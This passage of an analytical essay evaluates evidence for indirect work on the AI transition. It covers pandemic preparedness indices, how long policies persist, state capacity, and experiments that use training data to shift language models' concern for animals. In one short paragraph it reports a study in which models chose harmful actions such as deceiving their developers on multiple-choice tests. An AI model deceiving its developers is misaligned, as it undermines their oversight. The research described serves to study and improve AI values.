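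The evidence for the correction for missing deaths is mixed. The correction implies that countries with higher scores report a larger share of their deaths, which Ledesma and colleagues tested in 2024. Using IHME's estimates, they found that a 10 per cent higher score was associated with an about 11 per cent higher share of deaths reported. When they instead compared excess deaths with reported deaths, they found the expected relation in IHME's figures but not in the WHO's or *The Economist*'s.

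Separating islands from other countries is reasonable because sea borders are much easier to close than land borders. Boyd and colleagues also used a simple rule, counting any place surrounded by water as an island, so they had to include the United Kingdom, whose pandemic response is not regarded as a success. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced. But the index's producers did not say in 2019 that it would fail for islands. The split will be much stronger evidence if it holds in the next pandemic.

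The index's producers could have avoided most of this dispute by publishing a page in October 2019 that specified the death measure, the age correction, the comparison date, the countries to leave out, and how strong a relation would count as success. They had no particular reason to expect a pandemic within months, and probably nobody asked them for such a page. A charity that uses a similar index to claim a benefit for the AI transition can learn from this dispute to specify its test in advance.

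The episode is also evidence that claims about preparedness can be tested. Researchers checked this one within months of the first outbreaks. The evidence now makes it hard to believe either that preparedness made countries do worse, as the first correlations seemed to suggest, or that a country's total score reliably predicted how many of its people would die.

### Whether an index should predict anything

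Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that critics have used the wrong standard. They say preparedness measures exist to show governments and donors which gaps to fill. A laboratory network may be necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because leaders still have to use it and the public has to trust those leaders. Governments can hold one another accountable for building laboratories, but they can hardly do the same for the quality of their leaders.

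Stoto and colleagues also doubt that a death toll is a good measure of success. A country may do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards, or protect its rich citizens but not its poor ones, and a total on a single date doesn't show these differences. Because a country in a pandemic is a complex and changeable system, they expect to learn more from studying closely how particular responses worked than from correlations.

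Much of this is right. A fire inspector who finds that a building has no extinguishers has found something useful, even if her reports don't predict which buildings will burn. But Boyce sees little use in an index with no proven connection to what happens in real emergencies. The weaker claim that the capacities are "necessary but not sufficient" implies that countries without them should do badly, yet many islands with low scores did well. A defender could plausibly reply that the capacities become necessary only once a virus is spreading inside the country, but that adds another condition after the result.

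The retreat also limits the use of an index as a proxy. In the four-factor formula, a score that only records gaps can help to estimate *a*, whether a programme creates missing capacity, but not *b*, how much good that capacity does. A charity that defends its index as a list of gaps therefore can't use that defence to support citing the index as evidence of lives saved.

### What a higher score would have done

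Preparedness programmes don't usually work on the parts of the index most strongly related to deaths. In the 2023 analysis, the correlation with deaths was −0.60 for government effectiveness. It was −0.11 for the number of trained epidemiologists, −0.12 for rehearsing response plans and −0.03 for running emergency operations, and none of those three is clearly different from zero. The risk environment, which includes government effectiveness, was the only category that remained related to deaths with all three sets of estimates. Jang and colleagues found that it mattered in 2021, together with early detection, which programmes do try to improve.

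This pattern supports the case for making government work better in general, as Watney wants to do, more than the case for training epidemiologists. But nobody knows how much of the −0.60 correlation is due to effective government and how much to the wealth and trust that tend to go with it. The correlation for epidemiologists may also be weak partly because the index counts them crudely.

Boyd and colleagues estimate that a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. In a country of 50 million, that would be about 13,000 fewer deaths. The estimate comes from comparing countries that already had different scores, so a country that raises its score by 10 points through a programme may not see the same reduction. Ledesma and colleagues encourage readers to treat such an estimate as the effect of a programme when they call preparedness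 capacities a "directly modifiable tool".

To find out what raising a score does, researchers would have to compare countries whose scores rose with similar countries whose scores stayed the same over time, ideally after choosing at random which countries got help. Boyd and colleagues cite a study of 191 countries that comes somewhat closer, because it tracked changes over time. Childhood vaccination held up better between 2020 and 2022 in countries with higher scores. That is a real benefit, but the scores were not assigned at random, and the study measured vaccination rather than deaths from COVID-19. The index was new in 2019, so there was no earlier edition to show which countries' scores had risen before the pandemic.

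## Whether gains last and carry over to AI

A country that improved its preparedness in early 2019 had to maintain the improvement for only about a year before the pandemic arrived. Capacity meant for the AI transition may have to last 5, 10 or 15 years and then be useful for problems its builders didn't anticipate. In the four-factor formula, *s* is the chance that the capacity lasts and *t* is the chance that people use it on an AI problem. Researchers have studied similar questions in fields far from AI, so a funder can draw on their findings instead of inventing both numbers.

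### How quickly AI could make a gain irrelevant

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) wrote *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* after Anima International asked for advice on how transformative AI should affect animal advocacy. They spent two or three days on the question. Both mostly work on AI rather than animals, and they call their conclusions tentative.

Vaintrob and West separate a fairly normal era, in which people can still plan on today's assumptions, from a transformed era, in which AI has changed almost everything. They expect little about the world to be as it is today by about 2035. Campaigners' current methods rely on companies, laws and markets that may not survive the change, and any effects that do reach the transformed era could be harmful about as easily as helpful. Vaintrob and West therefore count those effects as roughly zero unless someone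 can give a specific reason to expect them to last and do good. They apply this rule however large the stakes, even when advocates point to the number of animals who may live in the future.

Vaintrob and West's main example is the cage-free pledge, a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. McDonald's may not honour its pledge once human labour has no economic value, and by then the company, eggs or cages may no longer exist. An earlier estimate of the good done by Anima International's Polish branch gave such pledges a median of 37 years of relevance. Vaintrob and West's alternative schedule, which allows for AI, gives them 9 years. If every year of relevance is worth the same, the pledges are worth about a quarter of the original estimate. Vaintrob and West call the schedule oversimplified, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind.

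The simplest version they mention is a loss of 10 per cent a year. A pledge then has a 90 per cent chance of still being relevant after one year, 81 per cent after two (90 per cent of 90 per cent), 59 per cent after five, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. The chances for all future years (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on) add up to the equivalent of 9 full years of relevance.

The same yearly loss has different consequences for work that is supposed to help with the transition. An early transition cuts short the benefit of a pledge, which does good every year until AI makes it irrelevant. But an outbreak-response team helps with the transition only once it has begun, so an early transition may come while the team's staff are still in place. If budget cuts close 10 per cent of the remaining teams each year, 59 per cent will still exist for a transition in five years, and only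 35 per cent for one in ten. A charity that estimates *s* therefore has to consider both the chance that its gain disappears before the transition and the chance that AI makes it useless.

Vaintrob and West write mainly about gains that AI makes useless. As exceptions, they mention flexible capacity and high-level strategy research, which may stay relevant in both eras. Watney's institutions could also be an exception, since he wants them to adapt as the facts change. A charity that funds vaccine stockpiles would need a different reason to claim that its work will stay relevant.

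### Six futures for an egg pledge

Lewis Bollard, a funder of farm animal welfare work, replied that zero was too low. He described six possible worlds in 2050 and asked whether the McDonald's pledge would still matter in each. Another commenter assigned probabilities to the six worlds.

| World in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter? | The commenter's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
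| People eat completely different food | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| The world changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AI turns out to be about as important as the internet | Yes | Almost zero |
| Nobody has built AI with general human-level abilities | Yes | 15% |

Bollard didn't think the worlds in which the pledge is irrelevant were obviously more likely than the others. If all six worlds are equally likely, the pledge has a 50 per cent chance of still mattering. On the commenter's figures, the chance is 15 to 20 per cent. Most of the difference comes from their views about AI, which they could form without knowing anything about hens.

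West answered that even the normal-looking worlds are probably stranger than Bollard imagined. Companies already feel justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rise by about 40 per cent, and a company run by robots in a new global order would have a stronger justification. A McDonald's that could operate without people might also have found something more profitable than caged hens, in which case the pledge would change nothing. West argued only that nobody should assume the pledge will keep its value, not that McDonald's would drop it.

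His remark about prices suggests a test that needs no forecast about AI. Evaluators can count how many companies keep their pledges through a year of high egg prices. If many drop their pledges over a 40 per cent price rise, there is little reason to expect the rest to keep theirs through a transformation of the whole economy.

Another commenter pointed out that a pledge could survive and still make no difference. If automation makes people very rich, they may stop minding the extra cost of cage-free eggs and buy them with or without a pledge. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, also in the discussion, has measured how much difference a successful campaign to change the law makes. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that AI's impact is over ten years away or won't be so radical. If 10 per cent of pledges are lost each year, a pledge has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

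### Laws that barely passed and laws that barely failed

Oregon has an income tax and neighbouring Washington does not, a difference that seems to go back to decisions made nearly a century ago. Freitas-Groff uses this example to illustrate how long a political choice can last. To find out whether it is typical, he traced what happened to more than 800 US state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) carries the abstract of his Stanford University study.

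He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. According to IRISS, Stanford's social science institute, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later than those that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

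Nearly 80 per cent of the winning policies survived, but supporters of many defeated policies tried again and won, mostly within the first few years or decades. The original victories achieved only the difference between the two groups, so an evaluator who looked only at the winners might give the campaigns too much credit. That difference depends on what Tarsney calls "complement persistence", which here means how long a defeat would have lasted.

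The right comparison is between policies that narrowly won and policies that narrowly lost, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. When a policy gets 50.4 or 49.6 per cent of the vote, bad weather or another item on the ballot could have decided the result. The two groups should therefore be alike in everything except the result, almost as if a coin toss had decided it. Comparing all winners with all losers would give the wrong answer, because a policy that wins 70 per cent of the vote is popular and would probably have become law sooner or later anyway.

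Researchers can look for differences between the groups, though they can't prove that the groups are alike in every respect. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) looked for such differences among 1,031 American municipalities that voted between 1988 and 2012 on funding to preserve land. Places that narrowly passed their first referendum had similar social and economic characteristics to places that narrowly rejected theirs.

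Gill and colleagues also show how quickly supporters can reverse a defeat. Municipalities that narrowly rejected a first proposal later held about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than those that narrowly accepted one, and passed about 0.28 more. Counting the first vote, a narrow win therefore left a municipality about 0.72 successful votes ahead, rather than one. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that many narrow losers catch up early and the rest seldom do.

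For a charity that campaigns for a law, the measured 40-point gap can replace *a* × *s*, given that the campaign wins, because it counts only laws that would not otherwise exist and are still in place later. If AI also makes laws irrelevant at 10 per cent a year, the gap after twenty years shrinks to about 5 points (0.4 × 0.12).

The gap is probably smaller for laws that most people want. Freitas-Groff estimates that it is about a quarter smaller after a century for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because more of them would have passed eventually. So the bipartisan support Watney seeks for his reforms also makes it more likely that they would have passed without his help.

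### Why ordinary persistence may be a poor guide

Freitas-Groff's study found little sign that people came to like policies once they had them. The explanation that best fits his data is that people stopped paying attention. A referendum brings a subject into the news, interest then fades, and few politicians reopen the question. He also found that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted somewhat less.

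If inattention protects laws, the AI transition could remove that protection. A rule about clinical trials that nobody has discussed for ten years might be debated nationally once AI systems propose thousands of new drugs. Legislators might then keep the rule, improve it or scrap it, and its survival until then would be little help in predicting which they would do.

A law also costs less to maintain than an agency, because it stays in force until somebody repeals it, while a team of engineers needs a new budget every year. Watney blames CAISI's lack of money largely on inertia, other priorities and low political salience. So political inattention can keep an old law in force and also leave an agency without the staff to apply it. To find out whether capacity has lasted, an evaluator would need to check whether the agency still has staff as well as whether the law is still in force.

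There is some reason to think that gains can survive large shocks. The 100-year estimate comes from votes held before the mid-1920s, and any of those policies still in force has outlasted the Depression, the Second World War and the arrival of computers. But Vaintrob and West expect AI to change more than any of these shocks did, and American states still had legislatures, courts and taxpayers after each of them.

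Vaintrob and West ask for specific reasons to expect a gain to survive, and details of law and contracts can provide them. They think parts of American law are unusually likely to outlast the AI transition. They point to dockworkers who lost their work to machines but still receive pay at home under contracts their union negotiated. They also mention that the US agriculture department must buy surplus farm products under a rule that could keep farms in business after people have stopped wanting the meat, so durability is not always good. West gives another example, a declaration protecting living beings from genetic modification, which sounds friendly to animals but could prevent scientists from breeding farm animals that feel less pain.

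A claim that gains last can be tested before any AI transition arrives. It would count against the claim if agencies that received help had no more staff or money five years later than similar agencies that received none, whether because the helped agencies declined or because the others caught up. It would also count against the claim if legislators rewrote a reform as soon as its subject returned to the news, or if most companies broke a pledge when it became expensive. Passing these tests would support the claim only for ordinary times, and the funder would still need a reason to think AI won't make the gains useless.

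### Whether good outcomes go together

Watney believes that, from an institutional perspective, "good outcomes are correlated". In his example, a world where officials respond nimbly to new biological and cyber threats is also more likely to be one where the US Food and Drug Administration speeds up trials of AI-designed drugs. He expects the same world to have quick ways of certifying self-driving transport and new electricity grids.

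If he is right, countries that score well for capacity in one field should also score well in others, and the scores should rise and fall together. Strengthening an agency for one task should also make it better at another.

Evidence that scores in different fields are correlated is much easier to find, but it doesn't show that help in one field improves another. Rich countries may have both good tax offices and good hospitals without either having improved the other.

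Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, tested whether state capacity is one trait or several. They distinguished the abilities to raise taxes, to keep order and defend territory, and to run an administration. They used 21 indicators, including the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes, the number of police officers, and how often a country holds a census. The data cover up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015.

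Capacity itself is invisible, so they assumed that each indicator reflects it imperfectly:

**indicator = *c* + λ × capacity + error**

Here *c* is a constant and λ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity. A computer searches for the hidden capacity levels that best account for all the indicators together. Hanson and Sigman tried versions with one, two and three hidden traits, running each search several times. Only the one-trait version consistently gave the same answer across runs, as a sound model should.

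This favours Watney's view that the building blocks are shared. Hanson and Sigman give the plausible reason that a state can't collect complicated taxes without good records, trustworthy officials and some means of enforcement, all of which it also needs for other tasks.

Their result is limited evidence for transfer. Failing to separate three traits in these data doesn't prove that only one exists. Many of the indicators are experts' ratings, and Hanson and Sigman acknowledge that the rating for bureaucratic quality may partly reflect analysts' impressions of a country's economy or society. If analysts tend to rate successful countries highly on everything, their ratings will move together for that reason alone. Hanson and Sigman also concentrated on tasks that nearly every modern state has to perform, and none of the 21 indicators measures how well a state deals with a new technology.

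### Evidence that capacity is several things

Brambor et al. (2019) developed one of those 21 indicators in *The Lay of the Land*. The indicator measures a state's ability to collect information, based on factors such as whether it has a statistical agency and a population register. Their findings suggest that different historical processes shape different elements of state capacity. This is compatible with a single trait in Hanson and Sigman's data, because two abilities can go together across countries and still have separate causes. But a charity that strengthens one ability has less reason to expect the other to improve too.

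Hanson and Sigman cite further research suggesting that state capacity consists of separate traits. Fortin-Rittberger found that large militaries are as common in states that tax and administer badly as in states that do so well. Cole found that administrative capacity helps governments comply with human rights treaties, while other kinds of capacity do not. This suggests that a stronger state would be better at keeping an agreement on AI only if it had the right kind of strength. Other researchers have found that capacity differs between agencies and regions of the same country, which a national score can't show.

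Capable governments also may not be the first to act on a new problem. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2022) studied more than 700 state policies over seven decades and found that larger and richer states were only slightly more likely to introduce new laws. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state adopted a policy was whether nearby states already had. Size and wealth are crude measures of capacity, and passing a law early is different from carrying it out well. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a well-resourced government will take up an unfamiliar problem on its own.

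In some of Watney's own examples, a capable state performed badly on AI. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom Hanson and Sigman cite, judges the American state very strong within the limited range of things it attempts. Yet it accidentally left the loophole in its export controls. It also has no quick way to give security clearances to the foreign-born researchers who founded and staff many AI laboratories, so many of the best can't use the classified channels between the laboratories and the government.

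Watney calls this kind of weakness an O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a government needs good analysts, legal authority and security clearances to handle an AI emergency, and the chances of having each in time are 90, 90 and 20 per cent. If these are independent, the chance of having all three is about 16 per cent. A charity that raises the first two to 100 per cent increases this only to 20 per cent. General capacity may therefore grow a great deal while barely improving how the government handles an AI emergency.

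These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they show a strong state failing at particular AI tasks, but nobody had first strengthened one of its agencies for another purpose and then watched whether the improvement carried over. Watney's examples of success are anecdotes. He recalls that a congressional aide he knew from work on skilled-worker visas was later essential to a reform of science funding, and that knowledge of building permits helped explain what was holding up data centres. These stories show that contacts and knowledge can carry over, but not how often they do, because people rarely remember the contacts that never proved useful again.

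### A fairer test of transfer

Funders could get better evidence by borrowing the method used with the close referendums. Suppose a foundation scores applications from local health agencies and funds those with at least 70 points. Agencies that scored 69 and 71 should be similar apart from the grant. Three years later, an evaluator could give both groups a task unrelated to disease, such as fixing a newly discovered flaw in their software, and record how many in each group finish within a month.

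A test like this can detect only a fairly large effect. If 50 per cent of the unfunded agencies finish in time and 70 per cent of the funded ones do, the evaluator would need about 90 agencies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. To detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, she would need about 1,560 in each. Few programmes are that large, so a small transfer effect could easily go undetected.

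The claim that the skills transfer would lose support if the funded agencies detected outbreaks sooner but did no better than the others on software. It would also lose support if, among equally rich countries, a rise in capacity in one field were rarely followed by a rise in another. Both results would be consistent with a narrower claim that the skills carry over only to engineered outbreaks, but the charity would then have to drop its broader claim about AI emergencies.

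A government's failure to act on AI is harder to interpret. Hanson and Sigman warn against confusing what a state can do with what its leaders choose to do. A health ministry may have staff who could help in an AI emergency but a minister who refuses to lend them. This still lowers *t* in the four-factor formula, because nobody used the capacity. But to learn whether the skills themselves carry over, an evaluator has to look at agencies that tried to apply them to AI.

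## Testing claims about norms and AI values

Few agencies have had to use their skills on an AI problem yet, so evaluators have little to examine. Claims about values are easier to test at this step, because researchers can add text about animals to a small AI model's training data and see whether its answers change.

In the animal advocates' causal chain, campaigns change what people write about animals or what they ask AI developers to do, which changes models' training text or written rules. In the next steps, models treat animals' interests differently, the difference persists in later models, and animals end up better off.

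Most experiments test whether training text changes a model's behaviour. The researchers usually write or choose the text themselves, as a developer could, so the experiments resemble direct AI work more than a public campaign. But a public campaign would also fail if training text made no difference to behaviour. Jasmine Brazilek of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that wants AI systems to show more compassion for animals, co-wrote the papers on most of these experiments. Her organisation also helped create the benchmark that several of them use, though the organisation has published results that count against its hopes.

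### How models treat animals now

How much AI models appear to value animals depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) presents a benchmark of statements that give animals less weight merely because of their species. The 17 models identified such statements with an average accuracy of 86 per cent, but often treated them as morally acceptable. Even the highest-scoring model judged only about 53 per cent of them to be morally wrong. By contrast, Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, gave two small models 50 questions with two possible answers each, and both models gave the pro-animal answer a higher probability on 48 of them.

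*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models avoid animal exploitation when they make purchases for customers. In one scenario, a customer wants a traditional spectacle in Seville and does not mention animals. The model searches seven real options, two of which involve bullfighting, and buys a ticket. The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. The best of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19 per cent of the time.

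These low scores don't prove that the models disregard animals, because the researchers made a harmful option the closest match to each request. A human travel agent who gave customers what they asked for might also score below 65 per cent. The researchers plan to find out what human agents would book, but have no figure yet.

They also told the models that they worked for a company that favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The average rise was 48 points, about as large as the gap between the best and worst models without that instruction. If AI remains a tool that businesses adapt for their own purposes, the business's instructions may matter as much for animals as the choice of model.

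An advocate could call models friendly, indifferent or harmful to animals depending on the benchmark, so a charity that wants credit for changing them should name its benchmark beforehand.

### From public writing to training

The booking study also provides weak evidence about public discussion. For each of the 13 activities, the researchers estimated what share of the web searches, news coverage and Wikipedia text about it concerned animal welfare. Models avoided an activity more often when that share was higher (a correlation of 0.58). They chose a harmless alternative 83 per cent of the time when the activity was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 2 per cent of the time when it was a camel ride in Morocco.

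Advocates would predict this if public criticism reaches models through their training text. But with only 13 activities, the usual formula gives a margin of error for the correlation from about 0.04 to 0.86. The total amount of welfare discussion, rather than its share, had a weaker correlation of 0.30, which could easily be chance. Some activities may also attract criticism because they are plainly cruel, and a model could learn about the cruelty from any factual description. The study did not measure how much of the criticism campaigners caused.

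In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) followed a campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that had made 125 edits to 115 articles, for example adding material on caged hens to articles about supermarkets. Anyone can check the edits, because Wikipedia records who added each passage and whether it survived. Most large collections of training text include Wikipedia, so the edits probably reach many models.

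To see whether the group's passages make a difference there, the researchers compared 36 of them with 36 others from the same articles. For each question, they compared the adjustments a model would make to learn the question with those it would make to learn each passage, then ranked all 72 passages by how closely the adjustments matched. The group's passages took 68 per cent of the top five places for questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same companies and organisations, they took 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

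The researchers then trained one small model on 118 of the group's passages and another on 118 random Wikipedia passages. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On text about animal welfare, the model trained on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4, 32 per cent lower than the other model's 12.4.

The researchers conclude that a few volunteers can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. They acknowledge that they measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. A model trained on passages about battery cages should predict similar passages better, whether or not its advice about eggs has changed. The abstract calls the test text "held-out", but the methods section seems to describe testing the models on the passages they were trained on, which would make the improvement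 even less surprising.

Brazilek and Dunn ran into the same problem. They had first used perplexity to compare styles of writing about animals, but the differences nearly vanished once the texts shared the same vocabulary. The models had learned the words of animal welfare without changing their stance. So Brazilek and Dunn wrote pairs of answers that use almost the same words about animals but reach different conclusions, and calculated:

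**preference = log-probability of the pro-animal answer − log-probability of the other answer**

Both figures are averages per token (a word or part of a word). The smaller model's initial preference was 0.77, which means that, on average, it gave tokens in the pro-animal answer roughly twice the probability of tokens in the other answer.

They then did 200 training runs, each on 100 short passages, changing one feature of the writing at a time. Passages with moral words such as "cruelty" raised the smaller model's preference to 0.89, and passages full of hedges lowered it to 0.66. Most sets of passages about animals lowered it, including those with emotional language. In the larger model, most sets left the preference at or slightly above its starting point.

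A charity therefore can't show that it is improving AI values by counting how many articles mention animal welfare. Text that took a position generally did more to promote the pro-animal answer than text that only described a scene. This weakens the case for Anima International's plan to work partly through Wikipedia, which asks its editors for a neutral tone. Still, 100 passages given to a finished model may have a different effect from the same passages in its original training data.

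### Whether the change survives more training

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a model on a huge collection of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A change made early on may not survive the later stages.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) generated roughly 2,500 documents in the style of official reports that linked concern for animals with good decisions and presented compassion as a natural trait of AI assistants. The researchers trained one copy of a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the documents, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both on Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), a benchmark of 26 questions. Another AI model marked the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they suggest less harmful alternatives.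 Both copies then received ordinary training unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | ANIMA score after documents | ANIMA score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples, although the paper lists gains that survive later training among its contributions. The starting advantage is also hard to interpret because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The other copy gained 11 points from training unrelated to animals, which suggests that ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions. In a fairer comparison, a model trained on documents about animals scored 55.7 per cent, while one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8 per cent.

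In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested which kinds of later training reduce a model's compassion. Their model, also trained on documents about animals, initially scored 60.2 per cent on a newer version of ANIMA. Training it on examples of generally helpful answers lowered the score to 35.7 per cent, while training it on examples of programming raised it to 65.2 per cent, though that rise could be due to chance. They conclude that training on programming preserves compassion. But with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, training on programming halved the score to 30.3 per cent, and training on helpfulness cut it to 15.4 per cent.

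The training on helpful answers may have made the model worse in general. Its score also fell from 56 to 22 per cent on control questions, which check that a model doesn't show moral concern for things that can't feel. The study included no model trained without the documents about animals, so it's unclear how much of the original gain remained at 35.7 per cent. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, a model trained without such documents scored 10.2 per cent, and 17 to 20 per cent after ordinary training. If those figures held for the newer version of the benchmark, a good part of the gain would have remained.

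The best evidence that the effects of early training can last comes from a study of how AI systems behave towards people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens. For one model, they added about 1 per cent more text, describing AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. On multiple-choice questions, this model chose harmful actions, such as deceiving its developers, 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained without the extra text. After both received the same further training, including more than two million conversations, the rates were 9 per cent and 34 per cent respectively.

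Concern for animals might also last if enough text expressed it. But the added text came to about five billion tokens, and the 125 Wikipedia edits would supply one forty-thousandth of that if each were 1,000 tokens long. A broad change in public attitudes could plausibly affect far more text than a small group of editors can, which is a point in favour of the older, public route. To test whether that route works, researchers would have to estimate how much the writing in training data has changed since campaigns began, and how much it would have changed without them.

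### Rules that developers write

Campaigners can also try to change developers' written rules. An evaluator can compare successive versions of a company's document to find out when a sentence about animals appeared, then check whether campaigners had proposed it beforehand. The same method works for government rules. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk but does not require a particular benchmark, so an evaluator would also need to check whether companies test for that risk.

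A written rule may have little effect on behaviour. Anthropic tells its models to consider animal welfare, and its Claude Opus 4.8 came first in the booking test, but its Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored no higher than 40 per cent. Outsiders can't tell how much the rule contributed to either result, because the models differ in many other ways. Anthropic could find out by training two copies of one model, one with the sentence about animals and one without it.

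### Doubts about later systems

Vaintrob and West accept that people can influence the values of today's models, but they doubt that these values matter much unless more powerful systems inherit them. They say this might happen because developers may keep using similar training methods and copy old rules into new ones, and because they may train new models on text that older models produced. Vaintrob and West consider both arguments fragile, since future methods may have nothing to do with written rules, and developers may remove a change that annoys customers, as a refusal to explain how to cook veal might.

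Training a model to show concern for animals need not make it worse at other tasks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that reason explicitly about animal welfare. These models showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts, including requests for fast ways to kill crabs, but still answered programming and science questions normally. Developers would have less reason to remove a change this selective.

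The booking test gives a small reason to doubt that newer models inherit older models' values. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 avoided animal exploitation about 37 per cent of the time, and its newer GPT-5.5 only 19 per cent. But with the ethical company's instructions, the newer model did much better than the older one. The newer model may just follow customers and employers more closely, which is what most developers want.

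Vaintrob and West also think competition may matter more than values. Farmers who care about animals still struggle to run cruelty-free farms, because crueller farms can charge less. In the same way, AI systems that spend money on animals' interests could lose out to systems that don't.

Friendly values could do harm. Suppose better technology would otherwise replace farming. An AI system with fixed ideas about how to treat farm animals well might keep farms going, causing suffering to animals that would otherwise never have existed. Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal when they gave another model extra text about AI systems that behave badly. After further training, it chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model.

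| Doubt | Can an experiment settle it? | Possible test and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Further training erases the concern | Yes, for a known training method | Put two copies of a model through the full process, one with added text about animals |
| Later models don't inherit it | Partly | Train new models on text from a more and a less animal-friendly model; methods nobody has invented remain untested |
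| Competition removes it | Partly | Offer businesses both kinds of model and see which they keep; a trial can't recreate an economy run by AI |
| It harms animals | Partly | Pose cases where a familiar welfare rule would keep a harmful practice going; the long-run effect remains unknown |
| AI values won't decide what happens to animals | No | The answer depends on who holds power after the transition |

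Despite these doubts, Vaintrob and West think it is probably good for future AI systems to have more animal-friendly values, and they prefer general values to specific rules about hens. Vaintrob also guesses that treating animals better soon is about as likely to shape future AI values as changing today's training, which would support ordinary animal advocacy. She makes this guess very tentatively and says she has hardly thought about it.

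### Precedents between states

Some non-AI work aims to change norms between governments. Its supporters may claim, for instance, that an agreement on pandemics will set a precedent for one on AI. If they are right, the AI agreement should borrow wording from the pandemic agreement, AI negotiators should cite the pandemic agreement, and governments should reuse some of its staff or inspection methods.

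An evaluator can look for borrowed wording by comparing the published texts, including early drafts, but has to allow for phrases that appear in most treaties. In the earlier example of two organisations' documents, long passages of identical text raised the estimated probability of influence from 20 to 71 per cent. If standard legal language produced such passages 30 per cent of the time without any influence, the estimate would rise only to 29 per cent.

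Shared details are better evidence of borrowing when they are unusual. Under the International Health Regulations, governments answer four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is unexpected and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. A 24-hour deadline in an AI agreement would be weak evidence of borrowing, because European cybersecurity law uses the same deadline for early warnings. An AI agreement that asked four closely matching questions and required two yes answers would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

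Delegate lists and public career records can show whether the same people worked on both agreements. But diplomats change subjects often, so the evaluator needs a comparison. If 20 per cent of the delegates at AI talks had worked on the pandemic agreement, but so had 18 per cent of the delegates at fisheries talks, the overlap would be little evidence of a particular link between the pandemic agreement and the AI talks. She can compare inspection manuals in the same way, but two inspectorates may both use surprise visits because they are effective.

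Speeches and negotiating records show who cited the earlier agreement, but negotiators often cite respected precedents to defend positions they already hold. They can also draw opposite lessons from the same treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectorate. One government could cite it to show that states can agree on a ban without inspections, and another to show the problems with such a ban. Suppose negotiators would cite a precedent 80 per cent of the time if it had influenced them and 60 per cent if it had not. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the precedent had influenced them should raise that estimate to only 25 per cent after seeing a citation.

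Dated drafts can be stronger evidence than a citation. If a government opposed compulsory reporting of AI incidents, studied how the health rules worked, and then proposed a version of them, the precedent probably had some effect. If its first draft already contained the reporting rule and only a later speech mentioned the health rules, the government may have wanted the rule anyway.

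## Forecasts and indicators fixed in advance

An evaluator who compares two signed treaties already knows which details they share, so she can easily persuade herself that those are the details that matter. Supporters of a pandemic agreement could prevent this by writing down now which clauses they expect an AI agreement to copy, and by what year. A claim is easier to test when the person making it names an observation, a date and a threshold, and says what they will do if the prediction fails.

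### Writing a claim that can fail

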